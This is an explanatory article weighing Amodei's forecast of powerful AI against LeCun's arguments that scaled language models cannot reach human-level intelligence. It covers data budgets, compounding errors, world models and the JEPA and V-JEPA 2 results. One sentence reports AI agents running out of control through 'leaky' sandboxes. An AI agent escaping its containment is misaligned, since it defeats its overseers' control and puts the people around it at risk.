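# LeCun versus Amodei on "a country of geniuses in a datacenter"

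## What did Amodei forecast, and what did LeCun say about it?

Dario Amodei and Yann LeCun disagree about how far the current kind of AI can go. In October 2024, Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, forecast AI that would amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly as early as 2026. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In March 2025, as chief AI scientist at Meta, he called Amodei's idea "complete BS" and said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI.

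Both men have a financial stake in the answer. Anthropic sells access to language models, and Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to nine or ten billion dollars in 2025. In March 2025 LeCun had little to gain by criticising language models, because he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on them. He has since left Meta and become executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, while keeping a chair at New York University, according to the biography in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions*. AMI Labs, which Brown University (2026) reported had raised over $1 billion, is building the alternative he favours, so he now stands to profit if investors lose faith in language models.

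### Language models and scaling

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text. A token is a unit of text, about three bytes or most of a word. From the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, the network computes P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), a probability for each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the input, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. LeCun described this procedure in similar terms on Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology Podcast. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. Developers usually add further stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it to make rewarded behavior more likely.

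Amodei has long believed in scaling, which means improving a model by giving it more computation, data and parameters without changing the basic method. He told Patel that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, called "The Big Blob of Compute", that clever new techniques matter very little. His list of what does matter includes the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and a training objective that keeps working as everything else grows. The two remaining items concern numerical stability.

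Amodei's "scaling" includes reinforcement learning as well as training a network on more text. He said that performance on mathematics contests rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time produces about the same gain, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of other tasks. LeCun often attacks the narrower idea that more text is enough, and some of their disagreement comes from this difference in meaning.

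### What counts as a country of geniuses

The phrase comes from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do in medicine, economic development and government. He dislikes the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and writes of "powerful AI" instead, which he defines by six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
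2. It has all the interfaces of a person who works remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and it uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and carry them out by itself, asking for clarification where a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, though it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
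5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. Those copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

This definition is demanding. A model would fail it if it proved theorems brilliantly but lost track of a two-week project, or if it wrote superb code but handled video worse than a good human editor. Amodei also gave a separate date for the fifth property, expecting computing clusters to be big enough for millions of copies by about 2027.

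Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, has no body, so a system could qualify without being able to load a dishwasher, whereas LeCun's "human-level AI" includes an understanding of the physical world. Amodei also wrote that the system would be "likely similar to today's LLMs in form", though it might use a different architecture, combine several models or need different training. If a new design met the definition before LLMs did, Amodei's forecast would come true without refuting LeCun's criticism of LLMs.

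Amodei expected the large benefits to come over the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, not overnight, because cells can only grow so fast and clinical trials take years.

### Amodei's dates

Amodei wrote in the October 2024 essay that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but that it could also take much longer. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he told interviewers that AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything around 2027 or not long after.

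In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this view to Amodei's essay, which had said only that powerful AI "could" arrive that early. Anthropic also slightly weakened the first property of powerful AI, from being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner to "matching or exceeding" one. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical analysis from an AI safety group, quotes the passage and calls Anthropic the only AI company with an official timeline of this kind. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

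By January 2026, Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI had moved to 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI, Amodei (2026) repeated the six-part definition and wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or possibly much further.

Amodei gave his most careful statement of the odds a few weeks later, in the interview with Patel of 13 February 2026. He put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, and the rest to doubt about whether the technology could master tasks whose results nobody can check automatically. His examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel. He was still "almost certain" of a path to those, because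 he already saw models carry over what they had learned on checkable tasks. He expected models to handle software engineering from end to end in one or two years. He also guessed, at roughly even odds, that the whole country of geniuses would arrive in one to three years, a range that also appears in a published summary of the interview.

Amodei made two forecasts with very different levels of confidence, though both critics and admirers tend to quote only the bolder, earlier one. He gave powerful AI about even odds of arriving by early 2029, so he would not be badly wrong if it hadn't arrived by then. He would be badly wrong if it still hadn't arrived by 2036, because he was much more confident in that forecast.

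In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) made the forecast conditional on scaling laws, the measured regularities by which models improve as computation grows. If they continued for "only a year or two longer", he wrote, powerful AI was likely. Counted from that month, this means mid-2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date was about a year later than the one he had given twenty months before, but he now called powerful AI "likely" rather than saying it "could" arrive.

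Amodei's remarks of autumn 2026 contain no new date. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer and that developers must improve its capabilities more slowly. He told CBS that he had not appreciated how quickly it would progress, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* quotes him calling the speed a "warning sign". He also said that a slowdown might provide "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). He did not define "critical levels", but he plainly thought that models had not yet reached them and would before long.

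### LeCun's answer of March 2025

LeCun made his best-known reply on the Big Technology Podcast episode of 19 March 2025. Kantrowitz had asked him about the money going into AI. Investors had just put $6.6 billion into OpenAI and several billion more into Anthropic, which looked like a problem if language models were running into diminishing returns, as LeCun had been saying. LeCun first discussed what the technology could become. He then defended the spending on data centres, at least Meta's, on the grounds that a billion people would probably use its assistant even without any breakthrough. He referred only to "more adventurous colleagues", but the phrase he dismissed was Amodei's. His answer combined several claims that can be true or false independently.

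LeCun's broadest claim was about method. He said nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", according to the transcription in *AMI not AGI?* on the linguistics blog Language Log. The claim has no deadline, and it depends heavily on the word "just". Earlier in the interview, LeCun had allowed that a future system might contain an LLM as one component, which would turn abstract thoughts into language much as Broca's area does in the human brain. A hybrid that reached human level would therefore not refute his claim, and people could argue for years over how much a model has to change before it stops being a scaled-up LLM.

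LeCun's claim about timing was much easier to prove wrong. He said human-level AI would not arrive "within the next two years", and at the same time called the country of geniuses "complete BS". Taken together, the two remarks imply that Amodei's system would not arrive before about March 2027, a period that includes all of Anthropic's official window of late 2026 or early 2027.

LeCun expected instead that systems trained on enough data would answer any question a reasonable person might ask, and that using one would feel like having a PhD at one's side. But such a system would be a machine with "gigantic memory and retrieval ability", unable to invent solutions to new problems, which is what a PhD is for. He had already divided intellectual work into recalling known answers, solving problems that someone else has posed, and asking the right question. He thought LLMs were really good at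 recall, poor at new problems and worse at finding questions. His claim about new problems is the easiest part of his answer to test, because a model that solved a previously unsolved problem would be direct evidence against it.

### LeCun's own forecast

LeCun is not sceptical about AI in general. In the same interview, he said that researchers at Meta and elsewhere had early results with a different kind of system, which learns from video how the physical world behaves and uses that knowledge to plan actions. Kantrowitz asked when this work would succeed, and LeCun said that it would not happen within three years but "may happen between 3 to 5 years", meaning between March 2028 and March 2030.

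LeCun's forecast covered the step from research papers that demonstrate a new capability to large-scale systems that are practical for many applications and can solve new problems without specific training for them. The abilities he named were understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He did not promise human-level AI by 2030. He said machines that ask good questions of their own would "take a while", and that AGI would not arrive on a single day or come from a single company.

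The two men's dates are closer than their tone suggests. Amodei's even-odds guess runs from early 2027 to early 2029, and LeCun's window begins in the middle of that period. But a system that met LeCun's description could still fall well short of Amodei's six properties, and LeCun said only that it "may" happen.

### The dispute since then

LeCun has repeated the point many times and conceded little. In April 2026, according to Brown University, he told an audience there that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and again called this "complete BS". At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he called people who believe that scaling LLMs leads to superintelligence "LLM pilled". French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he also again ruled out a country of geniuses for "next year", meaning 2027. He granted that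 LLMs were superhuman at translation and at some coding, a more favorable assessment than the one he gave Kantrowitz. But he maintained his claim about invention, and compared LLMs to the printing press, which spreads knowledge but doesn't produce it.

The forecast also drives their quarrel over risk and jobs. If a country of geniuses is a year or two away, it makes sense to slow development and prepare for mass unemployment. Amodei has urged a slowdown and predicted that AI will wipe out half of entry-level white-collar work, as Fortune (2026) reported. LeCun thinks no such country is coming and that these warnings only frighten people. He advised high school students to go to college regardless, and told the news site Axios "Don't listen to CEOs", because they have a vested interest in making their products look powerful. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) describes that remark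 as aimed at Amodei's job forecasts. LeCun has often been harsher. On the social network Threads, while still at Meta, he called Amodei a "doomer" who was either dishonest or suffering from a "huge superiority complex", and "deluded" about the dangers and power of current systems, The Decoder reported. He used "deluded" again, and added "crazy", in the interview with Forlini (2026), published on 1 October 2026 as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In the same interview, he blamed recent incidents of AI agents running out of control on "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He may be right about the sandboxes, but that doesn't affect how capable LLMs can become.

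Amodei does not appear to have answered LeCun by name. His closest response was to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had accused him of believing that only Anthropic should build AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei called this an outrageous lie, and that Anthropic said he had never claimed that only it could build safe and powerful AI. These replies address the charge of a superiority complex. Amodei has argued with other critics about whether LLMs can reach human level, without mentioning LeCun.

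## Why does LeCun think that scaling language models cannot reach human-level AI?

LeCun has given five main arguments, some much stronger than others. Amodei answered several of them indirectly when Patel raised similar doubts. Other researchers have tested LeCun's claims more directly, in one case by using his own formula to argue against him.

### A child's worth of data

LeCun's favourite argument is a sum, which he worked through on the Big Technology Podcast. A typical LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens, at roughly three bytes each:

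30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A person reading twelve hours a day would need some 400,000 years to get through that. A four-year-old, meanwhile, has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the two optic nerves together carry 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A small child has taken in about as much data by sight as the biggest LLMs get from nearly all public text. From perhaps a tenth of that, a baby learns in its first months that objects fall and that they still exist when hidden. LeCun concludes that text is too poor a source for human-level AI. He was still arguing this from a simple calculation in late November 2026, according to 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

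The inputs to this calculation are rough estimates. In March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun put the eye's bandwidth at 20 megabytes a second and the training text at 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which meant the child had taken in fifty times as much data. A year later his figures no longer showed the child ahead, but his conclusion hadn't changed, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on the byte count.

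LeCun's argument depends on the premise that no amount of text contains what a child learns by looking. Counting bytes can't establish that, because one second of a nursery wall looks much like the next, while a sentence conveys a lot in a few bytes. Fridman made this objection, and LeCun agreed that language is already compressed. But he replied that models which learn by predicting parts of their input need redundancy, because they learn by finding regularities, so compressed data teaches them less. He added that most of what babies learn about the world is absent from text. Fridman disagreed, though neither man offered a measurement. He thought text conveys this knowledge indirectly. If he knocked a cup over, people would joke about it, and from a trillion such jokes a model could work out that cups fall and mugs break.

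People born blind complicate LeCun's calculation, because they grow up intelligent without ever receiving those 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. LeCun can answer that touch has a similar bandwidth, as he told Fridman. That would keep the byte count high, but it also means one channel can replace another, which makes it harder to rule out text by comparing byte counts alone.

Current models also train on more than text. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026) reports that LeCun, speaking in Seoul in October 2026, granted that LLMs learn effectively from text, images and video, but said that they still lack a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect. The sum proves nothing about models like these, so LeCun has to make the argument he uses for world models, which is that current models learn the wrong things from video because they predict its details and not its gist.

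Amodei concedes a related puzzle, which is that LLMs need trillions of tokens while no human hears trillions of words. He told Patel that an LLM starts from random weights, whereas evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, so pre-training (the long first stage of learning to predict text) falls somewhere between evolution and individual learning. He placed in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its input without any change to its weights, between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He said that models adapt very well when given a million tokens of context.

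He offered this as a guess, and also guessed that the puzzle doesn't matter. But it weakens LeCun's calculation, because if babies owe part of their understanding of physics to inherited brain wiring, the amount they have seen since birth is a poor guide to what a machine would need.

### Search

LeCun's second argument concerns how an LLM arrives at an answer. Reasoning, in the classical AI sense he uses, requires a way to test whether a problem is solved and a search through possible solutions until one passes. An LLM on its own produces one token after another. As LeCun pointed out to Fridman, it also uses the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible.

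Developers have two workarounds, and LeCun considers both primitive. In chain-of-thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, which gives it more tokens and therefore more computation. He admits that this "surprisingly" works to some extent. In generate-and-select, the model produces many complete answers and a separate system picks the best. He compared this to writing a program by generating more or less random instructions and checking which of the resulting programs run.

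He says people don't search that way. If you picture a cube and turn it 90 degrees about its vertical axis, you can tell at once, without words, that it will look the same. He wants machines to search in a similar abstract space. A network would score how badly a candidate answer fits the question, with zero for a good fit, and the system would adjust its internal representation of the answer until the score was as low as possible. A decoder would then put the result into words.

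LeCun's older remarks understate how much reinforcement learning has changed language models. He acknowledged in the conversation with Manyika that a computer can rate a model's output by running a program or checking a proof. Developers once used such ratings to choose among finished outputs, and now use them to adjust the model's weights. Models trained this way can write a long chain of thought, drop an approach that fails and try another. LeCun's point about constant computation is also much weaker now, because a model can use more tokens on a hard problem.

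LeCun defends his argument by saying that systems which search are "no longer pure LLMs". That is a reasonable definition, but it means his argument is about a kind of model that the leading companies have moved beyond. He also exempts coding and mathematics, where, he told Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, manipulating symbols is "kind of the substrate of reasoning". He made a similar exception in Seoul, where he said that next-word prediction does well on predictable sequences but that most of the real world is far less predictable than language, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

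This is a retreat from March 2025, when LeCun said, with no exception for mathematics, that LLMs couldn't invent solutions to new problems. By October 2026 he was granting that AI proves theorems. His case now rests on the complaint that searching through text is inefficient and the fact that many problems have no automatic check. Inefficiency makes LLMs expensive but doesn't limit what they can do. The lack of a check is more serious, and Amodei's own remaining doubt is about tasks that lack one.

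### Accumulating errors

LeCun's most quoted argument is a formula. He showed it at a New York University debate in March 2023, on a slide that declared autoregressive LLMs "doomed" (autoregressive means that each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next). PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reproduces the wording. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

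P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model makes one error per thousand tokens (e = 0.001), a 1,000-token answer is correct 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is correct about one time in 22,000. Better training lowers e, but unless e reaches zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong.

Nobody disputes the algebra, but the argument rests on assumptions that Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one. LeCun acknowledged to Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption."

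Errors are sometimes independent. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined how models add long numbers and found that some of them make errors on a certain kind of carry as if independently, with the same probability p each time. Their chance of getting a sum with n such carries right is about (1 − p)ⁿ, as in LeCun's formula.

In other tasks, models do worse than LeCun supposed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but the accuracy of even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more they planted, the more new mistakes the models made,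 and larger models were no less prone to this.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reinforcement learning had taught to think before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The gap between thinking and non-thinking models was just as wide when they had to do many additions in one go. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps without writing out its reasoning, while R1, its thinking version, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy. By LeCun's formula, that is an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step, and each step takes several tokens of reasoning. The task is artificial and very simple, so the result doesn't carry over directly to work like a month of engineering, but it does show that how fast errors build up depends heavily on training.

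LeCun's argument depends most on whether a model can recover from its errors. Miranda suggests modelling the process as a switch between being on track and off track. If a model goes wrong with probability e at each step and recovers with probability r, then in the long run it is on track a share r/(r + e) of the time. With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, that share is 91%, however long the answer. LeCun assumes that r is zero, so the share falls to zero. Miranda poses this model as a hypothesis to test and reports no results, but human authors complete whole books at much worse error rates than one word in a thousand by revising. A checker such as Lean, which tests whether each step of a formal proof is valid, gives an AI system the same opportunity to correct its errors. Even a recent formal treatment, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), derives its decline in reliability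 by assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

Another popular rebuttal, that only a few tokens are decisive, works only if the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than the text. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that 5% to 10% of tokens are decisive and that the others hardly ever matter. But if the same number of errors falls on fewer tokens, the chance of an error-free answer doesn't improve. For example, 90 decisive tokens with an error rate of 1.1% each also give a chance of about 37%. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of decisive tokens does grow more slowly, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured their error rates together on one benchmark.

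LeCun's formula therefore describes a model that answers in one pass without checking its work. It doesn't accurately describe models that do check, so it is a weak reason to think that LLMs are doomed.

### The long tail

LeCun also argues that developers can never prepare a model for everything people will ask. They can collect good answers to common questions and fine-tune the model on them, which he thinks might cover 80% of what people want. The rest is an endless long tail of rare questions, on which a system that had seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid". Covering more of this tail gets increasingly expensive, and he thinks the result is closer to a giant lookup table than to a mind.

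LeCun's best-known example involves a sheet of paper. On an earlier episode of Kantrowitz's podcast, he had Kantrowitz ask ChatGPT what happens if you hold the sheet horizontally in both hands and let go with the left. ChatGPT answered that the paper would float towards the left hand, which convinced Kantrowitz. Two years later, ChatGPT correctly answered that the left side would drop while the right hand held up the other side. LeCun said it was quite possible that someone working for OpenAI had fed it the question and the answer.

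LeCun gave no evidence for that suggestion, and if every success might be a patch, no success can count against his view. Problems that nobody could have patched are a better test. In a debate with LeCun, Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, pointed out that current models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, The Decoder reported.

Amodei replies that coverage was never the goal. He told Patel that OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and handled other kinds of text badly. GPT-2, trained on pages from across the internet, began to generalise. Given a list of house prices and floor areas, it would continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression on data it had never seen. He thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

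Patel asked why, if models generalise so well, companies are paying for environments where models practise using Slack. Amodei said he couldn't speak for other companies, and that the purpose was to collect enough varied experience for generalisation to appear. His answer is reasonable, but LeCun would have predicted the same spending, so it doesn't favour either man's view.

The long tail is real, but LeCun's conclusion also requires LLMs to fail on whatever doesn't closely resemble their training data. Their success on Olympiad problems is strong evidence against this in mathematics, but much weaker evidence against it for questions about paper, cups and furniture.

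### Running out of text

In March 2025 LeCun said that the returns from LLMs were diminishing, though he declined to say that they had hit a wall. Developers had already used essentially the whole public internet, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ tokens by his estimate, and were now licensing private text, generating artificial data and hiring people with PhDs to write more. He said that costs were "ballooning" and that the gains weren't that great.

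Amodei told Patel that he wrote his "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis when GPT-1 had just come out, and that he had in mind robotics and game-playing systems as well as language. Predicting text is one of the training objectives that he thinks can keep scaling, and reaching a goal is another. A model practising on problems produces new data as it goes, so a shortage of text would slow training on text prediction but have little effect on training towards goals. Amodei also reported in February 2026 that pre-training was still yielding gains.

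LeCun and Amodei may well be describing the same relationship between training and performance, though they disagree about whether the improvements are worth having. If each doubling of training produces the same improvement, as Amodei says of reinforcement learning, then each improvement takes twice as much additional training as the last, and LeCun can fairly call that a diminishing return.

Sinha and colleagues have a neat answer to this, which they get by rearranging LeCun's error formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish with a success rate s is

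H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. This gain of less than one percentage point could easily look like stagnation on a test of short questions, yet it makes the feasible task ten times longer. The calculation relies on LeCun's doubtful assumptions, and the paper presents it only as an illustration. In the paper's experiments, larger models also lasted many more turns than small ones, even where the small ones were nearly perfect on the first turn.

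### The four missing abilities

LeCun says LLMs lack four abilities: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. In 2024 he told Fridman that LLMs could do none of these, or only "in a very primitive way". He has kept the same list since, although the evidence has changed more for some abilities than for others.

LeCun has conceded the most on reasoning, at least for code and mathematics. He still has a point about memory. A model with a million tokens of context can work from many long documents, but in-context learning doesn't change its weights, so the model loses what it learned when the context ends, unless another system stores it. Amodei's reply addresses learning within a task better than learning over a career.

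LeCun illustrates the problem of planning with a trip from his New York office to Paris. He accepts that an LLM trained on similar plans can list the steps that people put into words, such as taking a taxi to the airport and catching a plane. But he says it can't work out how to get up from the chair, because that requires muscle movements that no text describes. He also doubts that it could plan for a situation unlike any it has encountered. To act intelligently, he told Gamble, a system must predict the consequences of its actions, and LLMs are "completely incapable" of that. That claim is too strong for software, where a model can change a line of code to make a test pass, run the test and try again.

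LeCun's case is strongest on the physical world. In Seoul he pointed out that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. Teenagers learn to drive in hours, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. An AI with this gap would not be human-level as LeCun defines it, though it could still meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI.

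## What is a world model, and what have LeCun's world models achieved?

LeCun wants to close this gap with world models. A world model is a function that takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns the state that follows:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

For a robot, the state might be the positions of its arm and a cup, and the action might be a movement of its gripper. LeCun told Manyika that a scientific theory can also be a world model, because it predicts the result of an experiment. LeCun didn't originate the idea of a world model, and Fortune (2026) traces many current efforts to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. LeCun adds a view about how a machine should learn the function, especially what it should leave out.

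### Planning

A world model only predicts, so it needs a planner to choose actions, such as how a robot should push a block onto a marked spot. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a paper LeCun co-wrote, uses a simple planner.

1. An encoder network turns a picture of the scene as it is, and another of the scene as it should be, into two short lists of numbers, z₁ and z_g.
2. The planner draws many random sequences of actions, each H steps long.
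3. For each sequence, the world model predicts the state after the first action, then uses that prediction to predict the next state, and so on up to ẑ_H.
4. The planner scores each sequence by its distance from the goal, ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖².
5. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has a good plan.
6. The robot carries out the first few actions, takes a new picture and plans again.

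The robot needs only a picture of the goal, without any reward or practice at the particular task. It searches in an abstract space, an ability LeCun says LLMs lack.

Errors accumulate, as they can in text, because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. In step 6, the system corrects them by looking at the real scene again.

### Why not predict the video itself?

LeCun spent at least ten years on video prediction before language models took off. He hoped that to predict video, a network would have to learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. He told Manyika he was surprised that such simple prediction worked so well for text, when it was much harder for video.

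He attributes the difference to the number of possible outcomes. An LLM only has to give a probability to each of about 100,000 tokens, which a computer handles easily. A small colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has about 10⁴⁷³⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, too many for any computer to list a probability for each.

LeCun's favourite illustration is a pen balanced on end. When he lets go, the pen will fall, but nobody can predict in which direction. A network trained to minimise squared error at each pixel does best by drawing the average of all the possible falls, a blur that matches none of them.

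Modern video generators avoid the smear. Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in many small steps, can produce one sharp video of the pen falling to the left without listing the alternatives. LeCun's mathematical objection therefore applies to writing out the whole distribution of possible videos, but not to sampling from it. His remaining objection is that a network wastes capacity if it has to draw details such as every leaf on a tree.

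LeCun prefers to predict a representation, which keeps some details and drops the rest. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is one of his examples. It predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and quantity, and ignores the position and speed of every molecule.

### How JEPA works

LeCun proposed his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022. It has two encoders and a predictor. One encoder turns what the system has seen, x, into a representation. The other does the same for what the system has to predict, y, which could be the next frame or a hidden part of the same video. Training reduces the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one:

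L = ‖Pred(Enc(x), a) − Enc′(y)‖

Here a is any extra information the predictor receives, such as the robot's action or the location of the hidden part. The loss doesn't involve pixels, so if the encoder omits which way the pen falls, the predictor doesn't have to predict it.

The same freedom allows the encoder to give identical output for every input. Prediction is then perfect and the loss is zero, but the representations are useless. Researchers call this collapse. Networks that have to reconstruct the picture don't collapse this way, because a constant output doesn't contain the information needed to tell one picture from another.

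Researchers have several ways to prevent collapse. Contrastive training pushes the representations of unrelated inputs apart. Other methods require the numbers in a representation to vary between inputs and not to duplicate one another. Some teams reuse an encoder trained earlier for another purpose and keep its weights fixed. Meta's video models use two encoders, a student and a teacher. Training directly adjusts only the student, and the teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's.

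Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compared this collection of remedies to a game of Whac-A-Mole and proposed a single replacement. They proved, for several standard ways of using representations, that the best distribution when the later tasks are unknown is an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud equally wide in every direction. Their method adds a penalty, SIGReg, for departing from that shape:

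L = L_prediction + λ · SIGReg

SIGReg projects the representations onto many random lines and tests whether each projection forms the right bell curve. A collapsed encoder produces a single spike, so it fails the test. The method takes about 50 lines of code and worked on more than 60 network architectures.

The largest LeJEPA model in the paper's abstract, trained on the ImageNet photo collection, reached 79% accuracy at naming what a picture shows, using only a simple classifier on top of its representations. That is respectable, but leading image encoders score 86% to 88%, though with a more powerful classifier and different training data. LeJEPA did better on specialised pictures. Models trained only on a set of galaxy images beat Meta's general-purpose DINOv2 and DINOv3 on that set.

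### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, June 2025), a Meta project, is the best-known test of LeCun's approach on real robots. The team first trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, by predicting the representations of hidden parts of each clip. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of its movements. The robot data included failures and had no labels for what the arm was trying to do.

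They tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. For comparison, they adapted Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations and doesn't plan with a world model. The table gives the average success rates.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
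| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2 clearly beat Octo, but the numbers are noisy. It succeeded more often at picking up and placing the cup than at grasping it, even though picking up the cup requires grasping it. The researchers helped with the pick-and-place tasks by supplying pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal, and the system switched between them on a fixed schedule. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that planning far ahead is hard, because errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

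The encoder was also good at anticipating people's actions. A system built on it used video of someone cooking to predict the action that would begin one second later. It scored 39.7 on a measure that gives credit if the right action is among the system's top five guesses, compared with 27.6 for the previous best system. Its accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

LeCun objects to scaling only when the training objective is wrong, and his own method benefits from scaling too. More video, a larger network, longer training and higher resolution together raised the encoder's average accuracy on six recognition tasks by 4 points, to 88.2%.

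A later comparison supports his choice of objective. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested the same kind of planner with different frozen video encoders on simulated robot tasks.

On clean pictures, the planner succeeded almost every time with V-JEPA encoders but failed most of the time with encoders trained to reconstruct pixels or to match related inputs. When the researchers corrupted or partly covered the pictures, the planner completed 83 of 180 episodes with the newest V-JEPA encoder and one with the pixel-reconstruction encoder. The encoders differed in training data as well as objective, so the objective may not explain the whole gap.

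### The JEPA papers of 2026

*LeWorldModel*, from March 2026, applied the LeJEPA method to planning. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model built on Meta's DINOv2 encoder. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object violated physics by suddenly jumping to a new place, whereas a change of colour had no statistically significant effect.

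Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) calls two preprints from late May the sharpest technical test yet of LeCun's programme. He co-wrote both, and one is much more encouraging than the other.

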